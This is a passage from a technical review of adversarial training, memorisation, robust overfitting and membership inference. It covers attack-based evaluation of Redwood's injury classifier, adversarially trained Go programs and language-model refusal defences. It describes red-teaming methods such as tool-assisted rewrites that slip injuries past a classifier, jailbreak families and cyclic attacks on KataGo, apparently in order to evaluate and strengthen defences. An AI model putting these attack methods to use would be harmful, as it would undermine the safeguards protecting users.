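$$\sum_i\Bigl[\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\bigl(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities the model gives the ten classes, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The label $y_i$ appears only in the first term, the loss on the unaltered picture (the clean loss). The second term compares the model's probabilities before and after the attack. Its weight, $\beta$, was 6.

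With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% accuracy on the training pictures, whether or not they were attacked. With random labels, standard perturbation training failed to converge, while TRADES still reached almost 100%. The table gives TRADES's percentage accuracy with and without augmentation (random cropping and flipping) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), two common ways of limiting overfitting.

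| Labels | Augmentation and weight decay | Training pictures | Training pictures, attacked | Test pictures | Test pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.73 | 99.65 | 77.53 | 37.47 |
| True | Yes | 99.50 | 97.28 | 84.26 | 49.16 |
| Random | No | 99.80 | 99.55 | 9.79 | 0.15 |
| Random | Yes | 99.25 | 69.62 | 9.67 | 0.24 |

Without augmentation and weight decay, the network trained on random labels still gave the assigned label for 99.55% of its training pictures under attack, yet it had learned nothing about the classes. Changing the perturbation at every step therefore does not prevent memorisation, since a network can store one label for a picture and all the small changes to it. High accuracy on attacked training pictures is no better evidence of task learning than high accuracy on ordinary ones. The network did far worse than guessing on attacked test pictures,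 because the attacker chooses the change that makes the answer wrong.

When Dong and colleagues used both augmentation and weight decay, accuracy on attacked training pictures fell by 30 points for random labels and by only 2 for true ones. This makes doubtful their conclusion that these techniques do not significantly affect the ability to memorise attacked pictures. Longer training might have closed the gap, but under the same settings the random labels were clearly harder to memorise.

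### Why the two methods differ

A network trained with TRADES can memorise in two stages. For about the first 25 passes through the data, accuracy rose on unaltered training pictures but not on attacked ones. The network first stored a label for each picture and only later extended it to slightly altered versions of that picture. Standard perturbation training has no easier first stage, because it trains on the worst altered version of each picture from the start.

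Its gradients, which determine how each step changes the parameters, are also less stable. After a small update, the search may settle on a quite different change to the same picture, and the next update may then pull the parameters another way. Dong and colleagues derived a bound on this effect. Let $J(\theta)$ be the loss on the worst altered version of a picture and $L(\theta)$ the loss on the unaltered one. For any two settings of the parameters,

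$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\epsilon K$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed change to the picture and $K$ limits how fast the gradient of $L$ varies as the picture changes. When the two settings are almost the same, the first term on the right is close to zero, but $2\epsilon K$ remains.

An upper bound allows for instability but doesn't prove that it occurs, so they also measured it. When they moved the parameters a short way in a random direction, the gradient changed abruptly under standard perturbation training and much more smoothly under TRADES. Attack size also mattered, as the bound suggests. Standard perturbation training could fit random labels when the allowed change was 1/255, but not when it was 2/255 or more. Larger networks and other optimisers did not help.

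The most direct evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who began training with the clean loss alone and gradually replaced it with the standard adversarial loss. Training on random labels then converged. The final loss was the same one with which training had previously failed, so the network already had the capacity to memorise attacked images, and the difficulty was in training it to do so.

Standard perturbation training therefore cannot be assumed to protect a model from memorising. Training failed when 80% of the labels were noisy, but at lower noise rates the network eventually fitted the noisy training set. Its accuracy on test images peaked before that, which suggests that it learned the simpler patterns first and the wrong labels later.

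### Robust overfitting

The sequence is similar when all the labels are correct. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks by standard perturbation training and tested them throughout. After they lowered the learning rate at 100 passes on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test pictures briefly rose to 56.8%, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They called this robust overfitting.

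The table compares results, in per cent, at the point of highest attacked test accuracy and at the end of training. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set | Attacked test pictures, best point | Attacked test pictures, end | Ordinary test pictures, best point | Ordinary test pictures, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
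| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller data sets, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while accuracy under attack fell by 7 to 8 points, so a developer who watched only ordinary test accuracy would miss the decline. On ImageNet, both kinds of accuracy fell, though the results fluctuated a good deal between passes.

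The networks' gains late in training evidently did not carry over to attacked test images, but most of what they had learned earlier did, since 48.6% is still far above what a network with no knowledge of the classes would score under attack.

The choice of stopping point can also create a misleading gain. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on standard perturbation training. Rice and colleagues found that this result was due to stopping training early. When they stopped standard perturbation training at its own best point, it reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack.

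No other single remedy worked better than stopping early. Stopping a smaller network's training when its accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures peaked gave 53.1%. Blanking out part of each training picture gave 51.2% at the end of training, and a penalty on large parameters gave 44.8%.

### Memorised labels as an explanation

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the usual one-hot labels, which set the training target at 100% for the correct class and 0% for all others. These labels suit a clear picture of a cat. But some pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can make a cat look more like a dog. A target of 100% "cat" is too high for the altered picture, so the label acts like a partly wrong one. On their account, the network first learns the easy pictures and later memorises the one-hot labels of the hard ones, which distorts its answers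 to similar test pictures.

They offer two observations in support. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the allowed change was small, and small changes move fewer pictures close to a boundary. But a smaller attack is also an easier problem, which could also explain the result. Second, they trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training pictures by their loss under attack. The rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical, so much the same pictures were hard for both networks. This shows that difficulty depends largely on the pictures, but not that memorising the hard ones causes the decline.

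Tests of remedies give more direct evidence about the cause. The figures below are percentages, again for CIFAR-10 but with a smaller residual network. Label smoothing lowers the 100% target by the same amount for every picture. Temporal ensembling penalises the network for departing from the running average of its earlier predictions for a picture, so the target is softer when those predictions were less confident. Co-teaching trains two networks. Each network filters out examples that look mislabelled and passes the rest to the other.

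| Training method | Attacked test pictures, best point | Attacked test pictures, end | Ordinary test pictures, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard perturbation training | 52.64 | 44.92 | 84.82 |
| With label smoothing | 53.70 | 48.90 | 85.16 |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.79 | 54.83 | 82.79 |
| With co-teaching | 51.27 | 50.52 | 82.22 |

If some labels are too confident and others are not, a correction that varies by image should work better than a uniform one. Temporal ensembling did reduce the decline much more than label smoothing. Co-teaching, which leaves out suspect examples, almost removed the decline, which also fits. Neither result is decisive, because temporal ensembling also steadies training in general and co-teaching changes the amount of data.

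Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, give a broader account that does not depend on faulty labels. They observed that, in both ordinary and adversarial training, networks suddenly become highly confident about certain training examples just as overfitting begins, which they call over-memorisation. In ordinary training, removing these examples for the rest of the run narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.42 points, while removing examples the network was already confident about widened it to 5.57. These differences are small. After the network stopped training on the over-memorised examples, its loss on them rose by only 0.01, so their effect persisted.

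In perturbation training, the network's confidence also jumped on the unaltered pictures, although the network had trained only on attacked versions. Lin and colleagues found that about 90% of the pictures in the lowest tenth by loss under attack were also in the lowest tenth without an attack. They report that removing high-confidence examples reduces robust overfitting. Co-teaching has a similar effect, although it leaves out low-confidence examples. These findings are compatible if the network has low confidence on the harmful examples at first and memorises them with high confidence later, since either method would then limit training on them.

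Robust overfitting may instead come from a shortage of data. Rice and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training. When they added 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, severe robust overfitting disappeared, although accuracy varied widely between passes. The best accuracy under attack rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. On this view, 50,000 pictures are too few to determine a robust rule well, so the network falls back on details of the particular pictures. It would still be memorising, but because it had too few examples rather than because the labels were unsuitable.

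Spare capacity cannot be the whole cause either. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks also overfitted, but larger networks generally had better test accuracy under attack. If room to memorise caused the damage, one would expect larger networks to do worse.

### Recognising training pictures from the model's answers

Other research measures memorisation using only a model's answers. In a membership inference attack, someone who can see those answers guesses whether a given example was in the training set. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) guessed that an example was in the training set whenever the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. Half the examples came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose the threshold that gave the most correct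 guesses, so a real attacker using this rule might do slightly worse.

They applied the rule to both clean and adversarial images. The last column gives the better of the two CIFAR-10 results, and all figures are percentages.

| Training method | Ordinary test pictures | Attacked training pictures | Attacked test pictures | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01 | 0 | 0 | 57.43 |
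| Standard perturbation training | 87.25 | 96.08 | 46.61 | 75.67 |
| TRADES | 87.99 | 76.06 | 46.50 | 67.08 |

Standard perturbation training and TRADES gave nearly the same accuracy on attacked test pictures. On attacked training pictures, standard perturbation training was 20 percentage points more accurate, and its training pictures were easier to identify as training data. This extra accuracy looks like memorisation that did not help on new pictures.

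Much of the 75.67% success rate reflects the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Guessing "in the training set" whenever the model withstood the attack would be right 74.7% of the time. Confidence adds more information on ordinary pictures. Guessing only from whether the model's answer was correct would succeed 56.4% of the time there, but the confidence threshold reached 74.89%. The model classified most new ordinary pictures correctly but with less confidence than its training pictures, a difference that test accuracy does not measure.

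Several variations of the experiment link the leak to the adversarial training itself. When Song and colleagues attacked only half of the training pictures, the share of correct guesses fell to 67.2%. When they limited the attack to 2/255 instead of 8/255, it was 66.5%. Larger networks, which fitted the attacked training pictures better, leaked more.

They also retrained the ordinary and the adversarially trained models without ten chosen pictures, one from each class, and repeated this with six different sets. Confidence in the omitted pictures changed more for the adversarially trained model, which confirms that its answers depended more on individual training pictures. The procedure is close to Feldman's leave-one-out score but measures confidence instead of accuracy.

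Adversarial training did not always increase the leak. Some methods train against a provable upper limit on the loss that any allowed change could cause. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, training accuracy stayed below 90% with these methods, and at most 52.7% of the guesses were right, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary model. A model that fits its training pictures poorly leaks little about them. Part of the leak on CIFAR-10 may come from training for too long, since the model's accuracy on attacked test pictures, 46.61%, is closer to the accuracy at the end of Rice and colleagues' training run than to the best accuracy during that run.

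Later researchers adopted stricter tests. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object to average accuracy because it doesn't show whether an attacker can identify any single example with confidence. An attacker could average 75% by having weak evidence about every picture, or by being nearly certain about half of them and guessing the rest. They propose counting how many training examples an attack identifies when it wrongly flags at most about one in a thousand examples from outside the training set. By this measure, their own attack, LiRA, finds ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks. *DeMem* (2024) uses LiRA as its main measure of leakage from adversarially trained models, partly because LiRA is closely connected with memorisation.

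*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA loses much of its advantage when developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting or start from a pretrained model. The few examples that LiRA flags most confidently also vary between runs. Its ranking of examples remains informative, so it is more suitable for comparing groups of examples than for concluding that a model has memorised a particular one.

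### When memorising rare examples helps

Feldman argues that memorisation can be useful, even though robust overfitting and membership leaks make it look like a defect. His argument is that natural data contain many rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once in a training set. Suppose one training picture shows an ostrich, labelled "bird", and resembles no other. The training set doesn't show whether the label is a mistake or the picture is the only sample of an uncommon kind. Memorising the picture and its label lets the network recognise the next ostrich if the label is correct, and does little harm if it is wrong, because few test pictures will look like this one.

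Wei and colleagues note that this conclusion contradicted the earlier view that memorising harms generalisation. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, removing memorised pictures from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones, though the difference was only 0.8 points.

That experiment measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the balance between the benefit and harm of memorisation may be different under attack. Memorising a picture of an ostrich helps only with pictures that resemble it, and adversarial training makes the network give the same answer throughout the region around that picture. If the picture is atypical, this region may come close to pictures of another class, distorting the decision boundary in a way that an attacker can exploit.

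The results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. During robust overfitting, ordinary accuracy rose by half a point while attacked accuracy fell by eight. Co-teaching, which left out doubtful examples, ended 5.6 points higher than standard perturbation training on attacked pictures and 2.6 points lower on ordinary ones. Some of the examples it discarded were probably useful for ordinary pictures, although having less training data could also explain the lower ordinary accuracy. Whether memorising a rare example helps may depend on whether the developer cares about ordinary or attacked accuracy.

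### Convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers

The measurements of robust overfitting and of leakage after perturbation training come from convolutional networks, most of them trained from scratch. Transformers can surely memorise too, since even the smaller BERT has far more parameters than the network that memorised 50,000 random labels. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on tables, RoBERTa evidently did memorise, because it did far better on its training pairs than on test pairs.

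Robust overfitting is less certain to carry over to fine-tuned transformers. On CIFAR-10 it began after 100 passes through the data, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three. A short run does not rule it out, because it began after the ninth pass with one kind of attack on SVHN. A robust starting point did not prevent it either when Rice and colleagues continued training adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

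Pretraining could also reduce leakage, since LiRA is much weaker against models that start from a pretrained network. But that finding does not concern adversarial training, which increases leakage in convolutional networks.

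## New attacks on adversarially trained models

Researchers who train image models against perturbations usually test them by searching for perturbations to new images, using the same kind of search as in training. When researchers train on adversarial data, the test is often weaker because they reuse examples collected to fool an earlier model. A stricter test is to search for new attacks on the finished model, using any method that works.

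### What a new search adds

Testing on a fixed set of adversarial examples can make a retrained model look more robust than it is. If annotators collect 1,000 inputs that a model gets wrong, its score on them is 0% by construction. A second model, trained on the same ordinary data from a different random starting point, will make somewhat different mistakes, so it will get some of the 1,000 right without being any more robust. Attacking each model anew removes this advantage, because attackers look for that model's own mistakes.

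Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, split the loss that a new attack can cause into two parts. Let $\hat L_{\text{train}}(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on its training examples under the worst attack of the kind used in training. Let $L_{\text{train}}(f)$ be the expected loss on new examples under the same kind of attack, and $L_{\text{new}}(f)$ the expected loss when the attacker has a wider choice of attacks. Then

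$$L_{\text{new}}(f)-\hat L_{\text{train}}(f)=\bigl[L_{\text{new}}(f)-L_{\text{train}}(f)\bigr]+\bigl[L_{\text{train}}(f)-\hat L_{\text{train}}(f)\bigr]$$

The right-hand bracket compares new examples with training examples under the same attack, so it grows when a model memorises. The left-hand bracket compares two ranges of attack on the same examples, so it grows when a model depends on a shortcut that works only against the training attacks. Testing on held-out examples with the training attacks measures only the right-hand bracket.

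Dai and colleagues also prove that the left-hand bracket is at most a constant times the "variation" of the model's internal features. Variation is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. Nobody can compute it for an unknown attack, so Dai and colleagues penalised variation under the training attack, and they report that this improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on several image data sets.

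A model that has learned the task can still fail against a new attack, because a good rule can give wrong answers on some inputs. The model may instead have memorised the training attacks, or learned a shortcut based on a feature they share. These explanations are easier to tell apart if we know how hard the new attack was to find, how similar it is to the training attacks, and whether the model rejects more harmless inputs than it did before adversarial training.

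| Measurement | If memorised attacks | If shortcut | If good rule with remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new attack, found with the training method | About as low as before | Higher | Higher |
| Cost of a new attack, found with a different method | About as low as before | About as low as before | Higher |
| Successful new attacks | Include small variants of trained ones | Lack the feature that trained ones share | Mostly difficult or borderline cases |
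| False refusals of harmless inputs | About the same | More, on inputs with the shared feature | About the same |

These are tendencies rather than strict predictions. The effort needed to break the adversarially trained model is informative only if the same attackers also try to break the model as it was before adversarial training. Otherwise, if they need little effort, they may just be skilled.

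### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a classifier that would almost never miss one kind of failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of a story and propose a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if it introduced an injury to any character. They built the classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 304 million parameters, on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction.

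They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased passages from the first round, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This gave another 4,904.

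Ziegler and colleagues removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so the amount of data cannot explain any difference between the classifiers.

Accuracy on ordinary passages did not change. In a test set of 100,033 such passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of them before adversarial training and two after. With only two misses to begin with, it could not improve much on this test. It missed so few because it rejected any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury. This strict threshold also made it reject about a quarter of the harmless passages, 25.5% before adversarial training and 24.5% after.

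In the new search, successful attacks took longer to find against the final classifier than against the original. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned contractors to one of the classifiers each day, without telling them which. With the rewriting tool, a successful attack took an average of 13 minutes against the original classifier and 26 minutes against the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Memorising the training passages could not have slowed the contractors much unless the contractors kept writing near copies of those passages.

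That exception matters, because many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), made this point four months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* on LessWrong, where he called the tone of Redwood's original announcement too positive. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up telltale signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust elsewhere. The timings cannot rule out such a shortcut, because contractors had attacked both with and without the tool to produce the training data.

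In a follow-up, Ziegler replaced the strict threshold of 0.2% with an ordinary one of 50%. The classifier then labelled over 99% of the held-out tool-assisted passages as harmless, although about two thirds of them contained an injury. Adversarial training had evidently raised the scores of such passages only slightly, which was often enough to cross the strict threshold. A classifier that understood the injuries would have given these passages much higher scores. Ziegler attributes the failure to a small model and too few examples.

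A colleague also used the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of injury, below its threshold. The search took about 40 minutes, longer than the contractors' average, but the injury is much more obvious than in their passages. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been cut the day before. Ziegler is not surprised that training on those did not remove the worst failures. We cannot tell from this example whether such blatant attacks had become harder to find, because we have no time for an equally blatant attack on the original classifier.

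There is also some evidence that the final classifier learned a better rule that still makes errors. It caught most attacks that had fooled the earlier classifiers, while attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining mistakes were therefore present before the adversarial training. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each passage had fooled, rated ten passages per classifier for how serious and how explicit the injury was. The passages that fooled later classifiers were somewhat milder. This is consistent with the classifier getting better at recognising clear injuries, but ten passages are few, and the exploding eyes are a clear counterexample.

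The false alarm rate stayed steady, so the classifier had not simply begun to reject more of everything. It could still have learned the shortcut Ziegler suspected, because ordinary stories would rarely contain the signs of an attack and so would rarely trigger it. Harmless passages written with the same tool would be a better check. Some already exist, since labellers found no injury in about 16% of the tool-assisted test passages.

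### Adversarially trained Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, and every attack must be a sequence of legal moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies the game because these conditions should make robustness easier to achieve.

Earlier researchers had trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat the adversary. It let KataGo form a closed ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger. Tseng and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

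Tseng and colleagues examined two kinds of adversarial training. KataGo's developer had been starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Separately, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which processes the board as a set of patches, because some people suspected that KataGo's convolutional network judges groups too locally to recognise a large ring.

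Both kinds of training worked against old attacks. The original adversary won no games against the KataGo version from the end of 2023, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. New adversaries did much better. The table gives their results and the number of "visits", which measures how much a program looks ahead before each move. More visits make a program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

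| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
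| Vision transformer | Cyclic, with several small groups inside the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these attacks are variants of the original. They differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but Tseng and colleagues report that people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. Someone who understands why a ring can be captured does not need to relearn this for a longer ring, but KataGo did, at least in part, even after training against nine successive adversaries.

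The model also beat the old adversaries in new games, so it had not simply memorised games. More likely, it had learned the shortcut of recognising danger in rings like those it had trained on. The main evidence is that the successful attacks resembled those used in training.

This evidence is limited because Tseng and colleagues trained most of the new adversaries starting from an old cyclic one, so cyclic attacks were a natural result. The long-ring attack is more convincing because its adversary started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and discovered it anyway. The gift adversary started from the same early version but learned a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This is a separate weakness, so it isn't evidence of how well KataGo had learned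 to handle rings.

The new attacks are harder to train when KataGo looks further ahead. Against the KataGo that had trained for nine rounds, the long-ring adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computation on a single graphics processor. The original adversary had needed longer to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the long-ring adversary won only 4% of games after 1,401 days, whereas the original had won 97% against the undefended KataGo. Adversarial training therefore made attacks considerably harder to find when KataGo searched deeply. KataGo may work out the danger by looking ahead, without having learned to recognise it from the position alone.

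Even the attacks that succeeded at deeper search took relatively little computation. The adversary that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits used 26% as much computation as KataGo's own training. Training against any one fixed attack also takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, since the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side in their nine rounds.

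The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it, and 78% to a version of that adversary trained further against the transformer. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness. But Tseng and colleagues had not adversarially trained the transformer, so the result cannot show whether a transformer would learn more from such training than a convolutional network does.

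### Refusal training and unseen attack families

Language-model developers fine-tune their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written or altered to make the model comply anyway. Jailbreaks come in families, such as scenarios that people write by hand, strings of tokens that an algorithm finds using the model's gradients, and rewordings by another language model that learns from the target model's replies. An experimenter can therefore train on some families and test on others, although a model that refuses everything will pass every such test.

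*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on five language models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained on three families of harmful prompts (plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and prompts found by one kind of token search). They tested on 2,115 new harmful prompts from these and six other families, 500 ordinary requests, and 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to shoot a goal in football.

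The table gives percentages averaged over the five models after training on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. AttentionSwitch, the paper's own method, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full network.

| Defence | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered helpfully | Harmless but harmful-looking requests rejected |
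|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 95.6 | 67.6 | 32.7 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

After full fine-tuning, four of the five models had lost most of their abilities. Each gave a helpful answer to fewer than 14% of ordinary requests and scored about 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is what guessing would give. The fifth and largest model, Gemma-3, still answered 96.4% of ordinary requests, so the damage depends on the model as well as the method. The evaluation on harmful prompts counts any response without substantive help as a rejection, so a model that no longer produces useful answers does well. On that evaluation alone, the three defences are practically equal, and all three seem to generalise to new families.

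AttentionSwitch raised the refusal rate without this damage. The figures below show how far the gain carried over, by family. They are the percentages of harmful prompts that OpenChat-3.5, one of the five models, refused.

| Attack family | In the training data? | No defence | After 30 examples | After 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Yes | 68.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | Yes | 48.9 | 74.0 | 94.5 |
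| Token search, training method | Yes | 35.3 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| Token search, five other methods (average) | No | 41.2 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Rewording by another model | No | 30.2 | 82.1 | 92.3 |

Five of the six unseen families are other forms of token search, so good results on them show little more than transfer between similar attacks. Rewording, the only unseen family of a clearly different kind, also showed a large gain, from 30.2% to 82.1%. This was greater than the gain for handwritten jailbreaks, even though those were in the training data. Five examples of each family were apparently too few to cover the variety of handwritten prompts. A family's difficulty can therefore matter more than whether the model has trained on it.

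Obidov and colleagues also searched for new attacks on the defended models, using token search and rewording. For this test, they trained the defences only on plain harmful requests and harmless ones. The models with AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of the resulting attacks on average, compared with 59.2% for undefended models. Because the training data contained no jailbreaks, this gain cannot come from memorising jailbreaks or learning a feature they share. The models must have become either better at recognising harmful requests in altered form or more likely to refuse in general. AttentionSwitch barely increased false refusals in the earlier test. If the same is true of the version trained on plain requests, better recognition is the more likely explanation.

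The new searches still succeeded about one time in seven, and far more often on some models. DeepSeek with AttentionSwitch rejected 93.2% of token-search attacks in the earlier test but only 71.5% in this one. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since the first version was trained on five attacks of this kind. The rest is probably due to the search, which in this test targeted weaknesses of the defended model.

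Similarity to the training attacks affected results in other studies too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a defence that trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, with a focus on prompts that people can read. Under new searches, its advantage over other defences was greatest for attacks that produce readable text and smaller for token search. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that their defence, which protects the end of the input, also helps when the attacker inserts text at the beginning or in the middle. Varying the position of the attack would also have been a useful test for the ELECTRA model that may only have learned to ignore the first word.

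Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that developers have concentrated on the wrong kind of attack. Adversarial training searches thoroughly for the worst perturbation around each training prompt, but the prompts cover only a small part of natural language. A model may therefore withstand an elaborate optimised attack and still comply when someone translates the request or rewords it slightly, which takes very little effort. Such failures suggest that the model has not learned a good rule for recognising harmful requests, because the altered request is just as harmful as the original.

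They distinguish attacks that exploit one model's peculiarities from natural prompts that mislead many models. An experimenter can tell the two kinds apart by trying an attack on other models. In their comparison, natural-language prompts generated against one Llama model worked on five other models much more often than attacks from token search did. Testing for transfer also helps interpret a new attack on an adversarially trained model. If the attack works equally well on models without that training, it exploits a weakness that the training failed to remove, as with most of the attacks on Redwood's final classifier. If it works only on the trained model, the training may have created the weakness.

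As a remedy, Hu and colleagues generate many natural prompts for each harmful topic and apply perturbation training to them. They report that this makes models considerably more robust to a range of attacks than earlier methods did. However, one of the attacks they test generates its prompts with the same technique that produced the training data, so only the other attacks, such as token search and rewording by another model, test whether the gain carries over to attack families not seen in training.

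## What adversarial fine-tuning changes inside BERT and vision transformers

Testing a model on new inputs can distinguish between two explanations of its behaviour only if the experimenter thinks of inputs for which the explanations predict different answers. The model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, are another source of evidence. For example, an ordinarily fine-tuned model and an adversarially fine-tuned one might each label 94% of news articles correctly, but their activations may show that one relies on a few keywords and the other on how the words fit together.

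### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations, without changing the model. If a probe can predict each word's part of speech from BERT's activations, those activations must contain information about part of speech. But the probe has its own parameters and training data, so it may have learned much of the task itself. In the extreme case, the activations only identify the word, and the probe memorises each word's usual part of speech.

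*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives the paper's results, in per cent, for ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks.

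| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. In the last row, the same linear probe is slightly less accurate on the second layer but more selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. Higher accuracy with the same probe therefore does not prove that one model's or layer's activations contain more grammatical information.

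*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a pure memoriser solves them best, whereas a real tag depends on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations. Selectivity is more useful as a warning sign when it is low than as an exact measure.

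Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The activations of a review classifier might reveal whether a sentence is in the past tense, although tense has no effect on the label. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Logic puzzles make probing somewhat easier, because researchers know which information the rule requires.

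### Ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning of BERT

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification tasks. For each task, they trained one version normally and another by perturbation training, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent on the word embeddings.

They tested both versions on held-out texts, first as written and then with the words in random order. Shuffling should do little harm to a model that only looks for keywords. They also used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "A teacher wasn't insulted by Julie" and "A teacher wasn't died by Julie". They hid that word and checked whether BERT's word-prediction layer gave the grammatical choice the higher score. This test needs no trained probe, but for dependency parsing (identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically), they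 trained a linear probe on the last layer.

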